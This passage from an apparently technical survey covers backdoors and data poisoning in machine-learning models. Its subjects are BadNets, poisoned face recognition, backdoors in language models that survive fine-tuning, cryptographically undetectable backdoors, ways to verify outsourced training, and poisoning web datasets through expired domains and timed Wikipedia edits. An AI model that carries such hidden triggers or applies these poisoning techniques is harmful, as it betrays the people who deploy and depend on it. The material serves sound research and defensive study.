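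$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = a\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial z}.$$

On clean Swedish images $a$ is close to zero, so $w$ stays near its random starting value. When a sticker appears, $a$ becomes large and adds more or less arbitrary amounts to the next layer. This may also explain why the attack was weaker than before. The attacker did not control how the new layers connected the trigger to the Swedish categories, so they could cause errors but not choose which ones.

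The researchers then strengthened the backdoor by multiplying the weights leading into the trigger neurons by a factor $k$ before releasing the US model. With $k = 20$, accuracy fell to 45.1 percent on Swedish signs with the trigger and 68.3 percent on ordinary ones. With $k = 100$, the figures were 30.8 and 59.4 percent. The average drop of 25 percent after retraining given in the paper's abstract matches only the version with $k = 20$. That version also loses 4.4 percentage points on ordinary signs compared with the honest network.

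### The sticker on an honest network

Gu and colleagues' stickers look like those of Eykholt and colleagues, but the attacker has more freedom in choosing them. Eykholt's group had to find a pattern that exploited the classifier's existing weaknesses, whereas a dishonest trainer picks the sticker first and then trains the network to respond to it. The 2019 journal version of *BadNets* reports that the attack succeeded with every pattern tried.

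An honestly trained network correctly classified 82.0 percent of signs with the yellow square, while the BadNet trained to give random wrong answers correctly classified 1.3 percent. Replacing the BadNet with an honestly trained network would therefore make the yellow square almost harmless. Gu and colleagues expect backdoors to remain a threat even if researchers learn to prevent input attacks, because a classifier is meant to treat inputs with some particular property differently.

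The trigger cannot be something that often appears on real signs, because the customer's validation images would then contain it and the errors would show up in the test. A rare but unremarkable object, such as a Post-it note of a certain colour, avoids this.

### Poisoning without control of the training

A backdoor does not require a dishonest provider. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017), Chen, Liu and colleagues assumed an attacker who can only slip a few labelled images into the training set, such as a dishonest member of the team that collects them. This attacker does not know the network's design or see the other training images. The target was a face-recognition network trained on about 600,000 images of 1,283 people. An attacker might want such a system to mistake them for an employee with access to a locked building.

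The smallest attack used a single photograph. The researchers added slight random noise to make five versions of it, labelled them with another person's name and put them in the training set. In all ten repetitions, the network gave that name to the original photograph and to every new noisy version they tried. Its accuracy on ordinary faces was between 97.50 and 97.85 percent, compared with 97.83 percent without poisoning.

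A more flexible attack used a pair of glasses as the trigger, so that anyone wearing them would be identified as the target person. It succeeded around 90 percent of the time using 57 images of other people with the glasses digitally added. These made up about one in 10,000 training images, a far lower rate than any that Gu and colleagues report. But this comparison makes the attack look slightly more impressive than it was. The dataset had an average of about 470 images per person, so for a typical target the 57 images would make up roughly a tenth of those labeled with that person's name.

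The number of images needed also depended on the trigger. To hide the glasses from anyone inspecting the training data, Chen and colleagues blended them into the poisoned images at 20 percent strength and used them at full strength only in the attack. With medium or large purple sunglasses, 57 poisoned images still gave a success rate above 90 percent. With large black-framed glasses, the rate was 7.25 percent, probably because thin frames change less of the face. With 577 images, every pair of glasses they tried worked more than 90 percent of the time.

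The attack was harder with real glasses than with digital ones. The researchers photographed five people wearing real glasses and had to include both real photographs and edited images among the poisoned images. With 40 poisoned images, real sunglasses worked in every photograph of two of the people, but the attack failed on some photographs of the other three even with 200.

Chen and colleagues also attacked a network whose earlier layers came from a clean pretrained model, so only the last layer learned from the poisoned data. The faintly blended sunglasses then needed 1,154 images to reach 95.12 percent. Five images were still enough for the attack based on a single photograph. Using a clean pretrained model meant that some of these attacks needed more poisoned images, but it did not stop them.

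### Tampering with downloaded models

An attacker who wants to exploit transfer learning has to get the corrupted model to users, either by publishing it or by replacing a legitimate one. Gu, Liu and colleagues examined the Caffe Model Zoo, a public collection of pretrained models. Users could detect a replaced file by comparing its hash, a short fingerprint of the contents, with the one on the model's page, but 20 of the 27 pages gave no hash. One popular model's hash did not match its file, probably because the author had updated the file but not the hash, and none of the 25 comments on the page mentioned it. Keras, a widely used software library, was supposed to check hashes automatically, but a bug prevented this. When the researchers replaced a hash with zeros, the model still loaded.

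According to the survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), the model-sharing site Hugging Face has since introduced digital signatures and automated scanning for vulnerabilities, but adoption remains limited. A valid signature shows only that the file is the one its publisher released, so the signature will still be valid if the publisher planted the backdoor.

### Backdoors in newer pretrained models

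The original experiments favoured the attacker. The networks were small, the trainer was completely dishonest, and the transfer test left the layers containing the backdoor unchanged. The researchers also knew the trigger, which let them measure a success rate that a real customer could not. Later studies have tested larger models and customers who retrain more of the network, and their results depend heavily on whether the attacker planned for retraining.

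Cui, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, planted backdoors in three language models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. A few words added to the end of a prompt made the models refuse to answer. When the trigger was a set of arbitrary rare words, in the style of BadNets, the initial success rates were 100, 46 and 87 percent. One round of fine-tuning on clean examples of the same task reduced them to 70, 0 and 4 percent. Plain backdoors can therefore be fragile when the customer updates the whole model.

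The researchers then searched for trigger words that would survive. Write $g_c$ for the gradient of the loss on clean examples and $g_b$ for the gradient on examples with the trigger. A small fine-tuning step of size $\eta$ on clean data changes the backdoor's loss by about

$$\Delta L_b \approx -\eta\; g_b\cdot g_c.$$

If the two gradients point in similar directions, training on clean data also lowers the backdoor's loss, which helps preserve the backdoor. Cui and colleagues chose words that made the gradients similar, comparing them only at the model's last layer to save computation. These backdoors still worked 100 percent of the time after the clean fine-tuning, and 99 to 100 percent after further training on mathematics and programming, which included some examples of the original task to maintain the model's performance on it. Without those examples, the backdoor's success rate on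 the 1.5-billion-parameter model fell to 67 percent, but accuracy on the original task also fell, to about 81 percent. A customer who tries to preserve a model's existing skills may therefore preserve its backdoor too.

Other recent attacks have also survived retraining to varying degrees. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) used the length of the prompt as the trigger, so there was no suspicious word to find. After fine-tuning on an unrelated task, the model still revealed its developer's hidden instructions in about 40 percent of attempts. Its accuracy on the new task was 91.55 percent, against 91.68 percent for a model without the backdoor, so an acceptance test on that task would have revealed almost nothing. *Inject Once Survive Later* (2026) backdoored robot-control models by altering only the parts that fine-tuning barely changes. After clean fine-tuning, the attack succeeded in 79.8 percent of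 real-world trials, compared with 36.6 percent for an earlier method.

Fine-tuning worked better in some of the speech models tested in *You Are the Trigger* (2026), where a particular person's voice triggered the backdoor. It reduced the attack's success rate to at most 2.3 percent in Whisper-medium, a speech-recognition model. In a model that handles both speech and text, fine-tuning on one clean dataset lowered the rate only from 46.5 to 32.5 percent on average. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) describes newer backdoors in image models that stay dormant until the customer fine-tunes the model, so testing the downloaded copy would not reveal the backdoor even if the customer knew the trigger.

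Removing a backdoor by fine-tuning can also damage the model. *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025) reports tests on a backdoored CLIP model, which matches images with text. Before cleaning, the model correctly classified 63.84 percent of the images in CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. Fine-tuning on clean data lowered its accuracy to between 40.77 and 52.39 percent, depending on which of three methods was used. The paper's own method, which does not rely on such fine-tuning, left accuracy at 63.89 percent.

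## What a customer can check about outsourced training

The BadNets passed an accuracy test, but a customer could also search a model's parameters for traces of a backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that for some kinds of model no practical search would find one. A customer can instead try to verify the training by repeating some of it, demanding a mathematical proof or relying on secure hardware. These methods can expose some forms of cheating, but none can show that the training data were free of poison.

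### Undetectable backdoors

In the paper's main example, a bank hires a provider called Snoogle to train a classifier that approves or rejects loans. The bank tests the classifier on applications it has kept back. But Snoogle holds a secret key that lets it alter any application very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested, so that the classifier approves it. Snoogle can sell this service to applicants.

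Let $h$ be a classifier from honest training and $\tilde h$ one from dishonest training, with the two possible decisions written as 1 and −1. The dishonest procedure also produces a key. Given the key and any input $x$, Snoogle can compute a nearby input $x'$ for which $\tilde h(x') = -\tilde h(x)$. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test $A$ that the bank might run, the difference

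$$\big|\Pr[A(h)=1]-\Pr[A(\tilde h)=1]\big|$$

is negligible. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size, which rules out trying every possible key. The bank may have black-box access (queries only) or white-box access (all the parameters as well).

The black-box construction uses digital signatures. Only the holder of a secret key can feasibly sign a message, but anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Snoogle adds a signature checker that runs alongside the classifier and overrides it only when an input contains a valid signature. This works for any classifier, provided that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Much of cryptography depends on them. Without the key, the bank cannot find even one input on which the altered and original classifiers disagree. Seeing some altered applications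 does not help anyone produce new ones.

This construction leaves the checker visible to someone who reads the parameters. It also adds components to the network, which a customer who specifies the architecture might notice. Fine-tuning may not remove the checker, because Goldwasser and colleagues show how to rebuild any network with one extra layer so that gradient descent leaves the network unchanged. A customer who tried to fine-tune such a network would at least notice that the training had no effect.

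### Hiding the key in random numbers

The white-box constructions apply to much simpler models. One is a network with a single hidden layer,

$$h(x)=\operatorname{sgn}\Big(\sum_i w_i\cos\big(2\pi(g_i\cdot x+b_i)\big)\Big).$$

The trainer draws $g_i$ and $b_i$ at random and keeps them fixed, so training only fits the output weights $w_i$. A dishonest trainer draws them from a slightly different distribution, chosen so that adding a secret vector $s$ to the input shifts each $g_i\cdot x$ by close to a whole number plus one half. Since $\cos(2\pi(u+\tfrac12))=-\cos(2\pi u)$, every term in the sum changes sign. If the sum was −0.6, a rejection, it becomes about 0.6, an approval.

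The tampered numbers look like ordinary random ones. Telling them apart would require finding short vectors in high-dimensional lattices, a type of problem that is also the basis of encryption designed to resist quantum computers. A second construction covers networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which replace negative sums with zero. It gives the random weights slightly more variance in a secret direction and relies on the difficulty of finding that direction, a problem known as sparse PCA.

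In both constructions, Snoogle runs the agreed algorithm on the bank's data and tampers only with the random numbers. A proof that it used the right program and data would therefore not rule out the backdoor. The bank would also have to supply the random numbers itself, obtain proof that they were drawn correctly, or have several servers, at least one of them honest, generate them jointly.

The white-box backdoors are easier to copy than the signature-based one because the same key $s$ works on every application. Anyone who compares an altered application with the original can recover $s$.

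### Ordinary networks

The 2022 white-box proofs do not cover networks in which training changes every layer, as it does in most deep networks. Goldwasser and colleagues call the result a proof of concept and leave open whether such backdoors would survive gradient descent. They also doubt that backdoors planted by data poisoning would be undetectable, because poisoning tends to leave statistical traces.

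*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives a further reason to separate the two kinds of attack. If a poisoner teaches a model a secret rule for recognising triggers using only labelled examples, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn the same rule. A rule that is too hard for the defender to learn is therefore also too hard for the model. In tests on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the attacker's and defender's success rose together when the secret was a single position in the input, and both stayed at chance when the rule was cryptographically hard. The result assumes that the defender already has examples of triggers, which a customer usually does not. It also does not apply to a dishonest trainer who tampers with the random numbers or writes the backdoor directly into the parameters.

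In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out another weakness of the lattice-based construction. Someone without the key can efficiently find input attacks at least as strong as those the key provides, so the backdoor gives its owner no real advantage, even though it is undetectable.

Their own construction does give the owner an advantage, and covers deep networks whose random, frozen first layer compresses the input. Its backdoor allows a large change to an input that barely affects the output. If the compression is strong enough, no test can reliably detect the tampering, even with unlimited computing power. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the bound on a test's advantage over guessing is $\sqrt{m/n}$, where the first layer turns $n$ numbers into $m$. To bring the bound down to 1 percent, the layer would have to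 compress its input 10,000-fold.

Two other groups have worked with image models closer to those people use. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026), Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues altered the final layers of pretrained classifiers and added random noise to hide the changes. On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate was 99.5 percent for a small convolutional network, 93.5 percent for ResNet-18 and 99.6 percent for a vision transformer. Clean accuracy fell by between 1.5 and 8.5 percentage points. Three existing detectors did little better than guessing across the nine combinations of model and dataset.

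The proof by Choudhary and colleagues compares the backdoored model with the original model plus similar noise, not with the original. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, object that honest training would not naturally produce this noisy model. Choudhary and colleagues reply in effect that the noisy model behaves like the original, so a sound detector should not reject it. That is a reasonable requirement for a detector, but a customer can still refuse a model with unexplained noise. Eggen and colleagues avoid the noise by strengthening a direction that the network already uses to separate two classes, but they only conjecture that their backdoor is undetectable.

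| Construction | Models covered | Customer's access | Basis for undetectability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature checker | Any classifier | Queries only | One-way functions exist |
| Tampered cosine features | One hidden layer, random and untrained | All parameters | Lattice problems are hard |
| Tampered ReLU features | One hidden layer, random and untrained | All parameters | Sparse PCA is hard |
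| Compressing first layer | Deep networks with a frozen random first layer | All parameters | Nearly identical distributions of parameters |
| Noise-masked changes | Pretrained image classifiers with ReLU final layers | All parameters | Sparse PCA is hard, compared with a noisy clean model |
| Strengthened class direction | ResNet-18 and a vision transformer | All parameters | Conjecture |

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) uses program obfuscation, which makes code unreadable without changing what it does, to extend white-box undetectability to language models. However, models without backdoors must also contain obfuscated code, and the method is far too slow for practical use.

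Inspection is still worthwhile, since real attackers may use cruder methods. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) report in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* on a multi-year US intelligence research programme to find backdoors in finished models. Looking for statistical anomalies in the parameters was fast but worked much less well on large models. Trigger inversion, which searches for an input change that would set off a backdoor, was more successful but needed far more computation. The researchers consider these methods infeasible for today's large language models. They also found that honestly trained models can develop similar weaknesses by learning false shortcuts, so a trigger-like flaw does not prove that the trainer cheated.

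### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A customer might be able to disable a backdoor without knowing whether there is one. Goldwasser and colleagues' 2022 paper suggests randomised smoothing, which averages a model's outputs over noisy copies of an input and is also used to defend against input attacks. The noise has to be larger than the changes that trigger the backdoor. A trainer who knows the noise level can design a backdoor triggered by larger changes, and adding more noise makes the model less accurate on ordinary inputs.

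In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) propose asking the model about random inputs that are related to the input of interest but not necessarily close to it. Suppose the correct answer is always three times the input, and a backdoored model is right almost everywhere but answers 0 for 7. The customer picks a random number, say 12, and asks about 12 and 19, which differ by 7. The model answers 36 and 57, and the difference, 21, is the correct answer for 7. The customer repeats this with other random numbers and takes the median, which guards against an occasional wrong answer. Even if the attacker corrupts every answer near 7, the result changes little, whereas averaging over nearby inputs would fail.

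The method requires only queries to the model, but the customer must know something about the structure of the correct answers. The paper proves results for tasks whose answers are close to linear functions, polynomials or a class of yes-or-no functions that includes shallow decision trees. It also shows that some assumption about the task is unavoidable. Recognising a road sign has no known structure of this kind. The paper describes its results as preliminary evidence that the approach could work on real systems.

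### Honest data in a dishonest order

A customer might forget to check the order of the training examples as well as the random starting values. In *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021) damaged models and planted backdoors by changing only which examples the training program processed at each step, without adding, altering or relabelling any.

Large models learn from small groups of examples called batches. After each batch, the program adjusts the parameters and then computes the next adjustment from the new values. Let $g_A$ and $g_B$ be the loss gradients for two batches at the starting parameters $\theta$, and $H_B$ the matrix that describes how the gradient for $B$ changes as the parameters move. With step size $\eta$, processing $A$ and then $B$ gives approximately

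$$\theta-\eta g_A-\eta g_B+\eta^2 H_B g_A.$$

In the opposite order, the last term is $\eta^2 H_A g_B$. For example, suppose a model has one parameter, currently 0, with losses of $\tfrac12\theta^2$ on batch $A$ and $\tfrac12(\theta-1)^2$ on batch $B$. With a step size of 0.5, processing $A$ first leaves the parameter at 0, and $B$ then moves it to 0.5. Processing $B$ first moves the parameter to 0.5, and $A$ then moves it back to 0.25. Honest training uses a random order, so these differences have no consistent direction, but an attacker can choose an order that makes them accumulate.

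Shumailov and colleagues sorted examples by their loss on a second, smaller model, so the attacker did not need to see the target model. The table gives the range of test accuracies for the four orderings they tried.

| Dataset | Normal training | Whole batches reordered | Examples moved between batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs, 10 classes) | 90.51% | 78.18–79.65% | 26.13–31.04% |
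| CIFAR-100 (photographs, 100 classes) | 75.56% | 51.48–54.04% | 18.00–31.38% |
| AG News (news articles) | 90.87% | 90.35–91.80% | 56.54–89.23% |

Reordering whole batches had almost no effect on the news classifier. The severe losses in the last column would also fail any reasonable acceptance test. A backdoor is more worrying because the model could still pass. To plant one, the attacker works out how a batch containing trigger images would change the parameters, then looks for genuine images $X_i$ that produce nearly the same gradient as the poisoned batch $\hat X$:

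$$\nabla_\theta L(X_i,\theta)\approx\nabla_\theta L(\hat X,\theta).$$

Training on openly poisoned images gave a CIFAR-10 classifier a trigger success rate of 99 percent. Training on genuine images gave 91 percent when the attacker chose them with access to the model and 68 percent without access, although both figures varied widely between runs. Shumailov and colleagues expect the attack to work better with larger datasets, because the attacker has more genuine examples to choose from.

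A customer could inspect every record in such a dataset and find nothing wrong, so checking the data alone does not show that the trainer was honest. The customer also has to fix the order of the examples, for instance by choosing the random seed that determines it, and verify that the trainer followed that order.

### Re-running the training

If the trainer discloses the code, settings and random seed, the customer can repeat the training and compare the resulting parameters with the ones the trainer delivered. This takes about as much computation as the original run, so a customer who outsourced for lack of computers would have to hire a second provider and trust that the two were not colluding.

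Even when the trainer is honest, two training runs rarely match exactly, because computers round their results and the order of additions affects the rounding. With three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total rounds to 101. A graphics processor (GPU) splits long sums among thousands of parallel units, and the order of the additions can vary between runs or types of processor. These differences can grow over many training steps. The customer therefore has to accept parameters that are close but not identical, which gives a dishonest trainer some room to alter them.

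In 2024, Srivastava and colleagues reduced this problem by training at higher precision than the final result needed, rounding intermediate values, and recording ambiguous rounding decisions for the auditor to copy. They obtained exact matches across three types of Nvidia GPU for models of up to 117 million parameters. The auditor still has to repeat the training, as Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *zkLLMPoT*.

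### Proof-of-learning and proof-of-training-data

Checking only part of the run takes less computation. In *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), the trainer saves checkpoints and a record of the data used between them. A verifier picks some of the intervals between checkpoints, repeats the training steps in each, and checks that the result is close enough to the next saved checkpoint. The original tests used image classifiers with at most tens of millions of parameters.

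Repeating a sample of training intervals can expose a cheating trainer only if the sample includes an interval the trainer tampered with. Suppose a run has 1,000 intervals, the trainer has tampered with 10 of them, and the verifier repeats 100 at random. The verifier has about a 65 percent chance of repeating at least one tampered interval, but only a 10 percent chance if the trainer tampered with just one. The verifier can instead choose the intervals with the largest parameter changes, but a trainer who knows this can keep the changes small in the intervals it tampers with.

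Proof-of-learning records were meant mainly to stop people from falsely claiming to have done the computation to train a model. *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) showed that a cheat could forge a record by altering data points until training on them appeared to produce the steps between invented checkpoints. This attack requires modifying the dataset, so it should fail if the customer supplied the data and checks each batch against its own copy. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) describes other forged records that pass verification even though they contain an update that honest training could not have produced. These forgeries are more relevant to outsourced training, where the trainer has enough computing power to do the work but may do it dishonestly.

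Proof-of-training-data, which Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed in 2023, aims to check more directly what data the model learned from. The trainer commits to the data and random seed before training and hands over checkpoints afterwards. The verifier repeats training for selected intervals between checkpoints. It also checks the model's loss on the listed examples, because a model temporarily fits recently seen examples unusually well. If the loss on an example barely falls during the interval in which the record lists it, the trainer may have left it out.

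Choi and colleagues tested the method on language models including GPT-2, whose smallest version has 124 million parameters, and caught the known attacks on proof-of-learning. But the memorisation test is statistical and works best when the trainer has replaced a lot of data. A few extra poisoned examples in one unchecked interval would be much harder to find. The customer must also trust the verifier not to leak the data or the checkpoints.

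### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it. To prove how a model was trained, the trainer first publishes commitments, short strings that fix the dataset and parameters without disclosing them. The trainer then proves that running a declared algorithm on the committed data produces the committed parameters. Unlike a spot check, the proof covers every step, and forging the proof should be computationally infeasible.

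Proving that training was done correctly takes an enormous amount of computation because the proof must cover every calculation. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, notes that training is much harder to prove than a single use of a model because training is long, often random and carries its state from one step to the next. According to Liang and colleagues, early methods handled little more than logistic regression. Kaizen, a 2024 system, needs about 15 minutes to prove a single training step of VGG-11, a small image classifier by current standards. At that rate, proving a modest run of 10,000 steps would take about 104 days. Proving that a model was trained with a particular privacy guarantee can take around 100 hours even on CIFAR-10.

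To avoid this overhead, Liang and colleagues prove a test result instead of the training. The trainer commits to a language model's parameters before the auditor chooses the test texts, so the trainer cannot adapt the model to them. The trainer then computes the model's score and proves that it is correct. Proving the main operations took 41 to 59 seconds on 512-token texts for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model. Verification took less than half a second. These timings come from benchmarks of individual operations, so a complete proof could take longer. The proof applies to a version of the model with rounded parameters.

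A regulator can check claims about a model even if its owner will not release it. A customer who receives the parameters can run the test directly. In both cases, a model with a backdoor will pass unless the auditor happens to include the backdoor's trigger in the test.

### Trusted hardware

In confidential computing, the processor provides evidence of which training program it is running. It runs the program in a protected area that the cloud provider's software cannot read or alter. It then produces a report, called an attestation, that contains a fingerprint of the program and is signed with a key the manufacturer built into the chip. The customer checks the fingerprint before sending encrypted data. Nvidia introduced this feature for GPUs with its H100 chip, and its later Blackwell generation also encrypts the links between GPUs.

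The chip does ordinary arithmetic, so it avoids the extra computation that mathematical proofs require and can handle much larger models. Most of the slowdown comes from encrypting data as it moves between processors. Nvidia claims that its Blackwell chips run at nearly the same speed with the protection on, but a manufacturer's claim is not independent evidence about a large training run.

The customer has to trust the manufacturer, the chip's firmware and the approved program, which could contain a flaw or take its random numbers from the wrong place. Physical access is a particular problem in outsourced training, because the provider being checked owns the machines. In October 2025, the TEE.fail attack used an inexpensive device placed between a server's processor and its memory to extract the keys that Intel processors use to sign attestations. The keys could then be used to make a machine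 appear to have Nvidia's GPU protections when it did not.

| Method | What it establishes | Cost | Model size | What the customer still trusts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full re-run | The recorded procedure produces these parameters, exactly or approximately | About one more training run | 117 million parameters for exact matches across GPU types | The second set of machines, the code |
| Proof-of-learning | The checked intervals are approximately correct | Repeating those intervals, storing checkpoints | Tens of millions of parameters | The unchecked intervals, the error tolerance |
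| Proof-of-training-data | The checkpoints are consistent with the declared data | As above, plus memorisation tests | Tests included GPT-2 | The unchecked intervals, the statistical tests |
| Zero-knowledge proof of training | The declared algorithm and data produced the model | About 15 minutes per step for VGG-11 | VGG-11 | The cryptography, the declared algorithm, the source of randomness |
| Zero-knowledge proof of a test result | The committed model achieved a given score | 131 seconds for the main operations | 13 billion parameters | The choice of test |
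| Confidential computing | The chip ran the approved program | Small, according to Nvidia | Limited mainly by the available protected hardware | The manufacturer, the program, physical security |

### Faithful training on poisoned data

Even a perfect proof would show only that the trainer followed the agreed procedure. In the earlier example with two classes of numbers, one false point at 17 moved the boundary from 5 to 7. An honest trainer given that dataset would also get 7, and could prove that it had calculated the means correctly. Chen and colleagues planted a backdoor in a face-recognition system with five mislabelled images and no control over training. Re-running the training on the same data would have reproduced the backdoor, and trusted hardware would have attested that the training ran as agreed.

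A commitment to the dataset is still useful if someone discovers the poison later. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes a system called ZkAudit. The trainer commits to the data and the model, and proves that training on that data produced the model. Auditors can later ask questions about the committed data without seeing all of it. For example, they could ask whether it includes a record now known to be false, but they would need to know which record to look for.

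## Datasets gathered from the web and held by shared hosts

Even an honest trainer passes any poison in the dataset on to the model, and large datasets come mostly from web pages that neither the trainer nor the customer controls. Most earlier research on data poisoning assumed that an attacker could insert examples. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways a stranger with little money could do so without breaking into anything. The attacker could buy expired web domains that a dataset still links to, or edit Wikipedia just before the site makes a copy for download. The researchers measured how well both methods would work but did not poison any public dataset.

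### Links to expired domains

Some large datasets consist of links. LAION-5B, for example, links to five billion web images and includes their captions. The images would fill several hundred terabytes, and distributing copies could violate copyright or privacy. Each user therefore downloads the images from the original websites, often years after the maintainers compiled the list.

The list consists of pairs $(u_i, c_i)$, where $u_i$ is a link and $c_i$ is its caption. The maintainers saw image $x_i$ at $u_i$ when they collected the link, but a later user may receive a different image $x_i'$. Carlini and colleagues call an attack that exploits this difference split-view poisoning.

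The easiest way to change $x_i'$ is to buy the domain. Website owners rent their domain names, and if they stop paying, anyone can register the name and choose what its links return. The researchers counted a domain as expired if four lookups, from two data centres in May and August 2022, all returned no record. They counted it as buyable only if a registrar also offered it for sale, and they excluded names held by speculators.

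| Dataset | Released | Entries (millions) | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 | 6.48% | 0.32% |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.10 | 4.51% | 0.61% |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 | 3.70% | 0.17% |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | 0.08% |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 | 1.19% | 0.12% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | 0.05% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | 0.10% |
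| LAION-1B-nolang | 2022 | 1,272 | 0.37% | 0.02% |
| LAION-2B-multi | 2022 | 2,266 | 0.55% | 0.02% |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% | 0.01% |
| OBELISC | 2023 | 353 | 0.09% | 0.01% |
| Falcon RefinedWeb | 2023 | 276 | 0.24% | 0.02% |
| MMC4-FF | 2023 | 375 | 0.14% | 0.01% |

The last three datasets appeared after the researchers first published their findings. For the other ten, the paper's text puts the share that could be bought at 0.02 to 0.79 percent. These figures differ slightly from those in the paper's table, perhaps because domain prices changed between versions.

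Older datasets generally have more expired domains, but new ones are also vulnerable. On the day COYO-700M was released, an attacker could have bought control of 0.1 percent of its images for $1,000, because compiling the list had taken nearly a year and some domains had lapsed in the meantime.

At July 2023 prices, $60 a year was enough to control 0.01 percent of LAION-400M. That sounds tiny but amounts to about 41,000 images.

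### Poisoning with fixed captions

The buyer of a domain can replace the image but not the caption, which is part of the published list, so an attacker looks for expired domains whose images already have useful captions. For example, to make a model mistake a particular photograph for an ambulance, the attacker could buy domains that once hosted pictures of ambulances and serve versions of that photograph instead. The model would then learn to associate the photograph with the word "ambulance".

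Carlini and colleagues tested this kind of attack on their own copy of LAION-400M. They chose images on domains that an attacker could have bought for $1,000 in total, replaced 1,000 of them, or 0.00025 percent of the dataset, and trained a CLIP model. The model gave the targeted photograph the attacker's label 60 percent of the time, in tests with ten possible labels. In a second test, they tried to make the safety filter of the image generator Stable Diffusion classify a harmless picture as unsafe, and succeeded more than 90 percent of the time.

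This is direct evidence that split-view poisoning can change a trained model, although the model was fairly small. It also shows why the share of a dataset that an attacker can buy is an imperfect measure of risk. 1,000 well-chosen images can be enough for an attack, while 41,000 random ones may include none with the right caption.

### Downloads after the purchase

Buying a domain affects only people who download the images afterwards, so the attack would be harmless if everyone reused old copies. To find out whether people were still downloading the images, the researchers bought six expired domains for each of the ten original datasets and recorded the requests that arrived. Their servers answered every image request with an error message, as the dead websites would have done.

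The researchers' domains received about 15 million requests each month, many from search engines and other crawlers. The researchers counted an IP address as downloading a dataset only if it requested at least 90 percent of that dataset's links on their domains, including at least one on each domain. At least half of its requests to those domains also had to be for images in the dataset. Over six months, more than 800 downloads met these conditions. Many downloaders requested links in the same order as the published list. That order is random, so the match is hard to explain unless they were working through the dataset.

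The researchers also looked for signs that someone had already used the attack. In CC-3M, they found one domain that had changed hands and now returned different images, but it belonged to a speculator who was showing advertisements. In LAION-400M, they found no malicious domain.

The LAION-400M result is weaker evidence because so much of that dataset had changed for innocent reasons. By August 2022, about 183 million of its images differed noticeably from the originals, and 4.2 million domains hosted at least one changed image. The researchers examined only a few thousand of these domains, including the 700 with the most changed images, so they could easily have missed a small attack on one of the others.

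### Editing Wikipedia before a snapshot

An attacker who buys a domain gains lasting control of its pages. An attacker can also change almost any Wikipedia article, but the change usually lasts only until another editor notices and reverts it. Half of all reversions happen within about five minutes.

Wikipedia forbids crawling its live site and publishes complete snapshots instead, so developers normally train on those. In 2022, snapshots of the English edition began on the 1st and 20th of each month. If an article contains a false sentence when the snapshot program reaches it, that sentence stays in the snapshot permanently, even if an editor deletes it from the website a minute later. Carlini and colleagues call exploiting this "frontrunning poisoning", because the attacker acts before the moderators do. Wikipedia supplied more than 75 percent of the words used to train BERT, an influential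 2018 language model, and 1.5 percent of the Pile, a later and more varied text collection.

The attacker has to know when the program will reach a particular article. A snapshot took nearly a day, but the program went through the articles in order of their identification numbers and at almost the same speed each time. If the previous snapshot started at $t_{0,\text{prev}}$ and reached article $i$ at $t_{i,\text{prev}}$, and the new one starts at $t_0$, the predicted time is

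$$\hat t_i = t_0 + (t_{i,\text{prev}} - t_{0,\text{prev}}).$$

An article that the program copied seven hours into the last snapshot should be copied about seven hours into the next. Wikimedia, the organisation that runs Wikipedia, published when each snapshot started but not when each article was copied. The researchers inferred the copying times from the public record of edits. The program copied each article between the last edit included in the snapshot and the first one left out, and edits to neighbouring articles narrow that interval. Most predictions were accurate to within about 30 minutes.

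An attacker who edits too early gives editors time to undo the change, and one who edits too late misses the snapshot. Suppose the attacker makes each edit at $\hat t_i + a$, where $a$ is an adjustment that is the same for every article. The snapshot program reached article $i$ at some unknown time between $t_i^{\text{low}}$ and $t_i^{\text{high}}$. Over a set $D$ of articles, the share of edits that reach the snapshot is at least

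$$\mathcal A(a)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{i\in D}\big(1-p_{\text{rev}}(\hat t_i+a;\,t_i^{\text{high}})\big)\,\big(1-\mathbb 1[\hat t_i+a>t_i^{\text{low}}]\big).$$

Here $p_{\text{rev}}$ is the probability that an editor reverts the change before $t_i^{\text{high}}$. The last factor is 0 if the edit comes after $t_i^{\text{low}}$ and 1 otherwise. For example, if the program copied an article at some point between 9:00 and 9:50, an edit at 8:50 counts only if it would have lasted until 9:50, and an edit at 9:10 does not count. Both rules underestimate the attacker's success.

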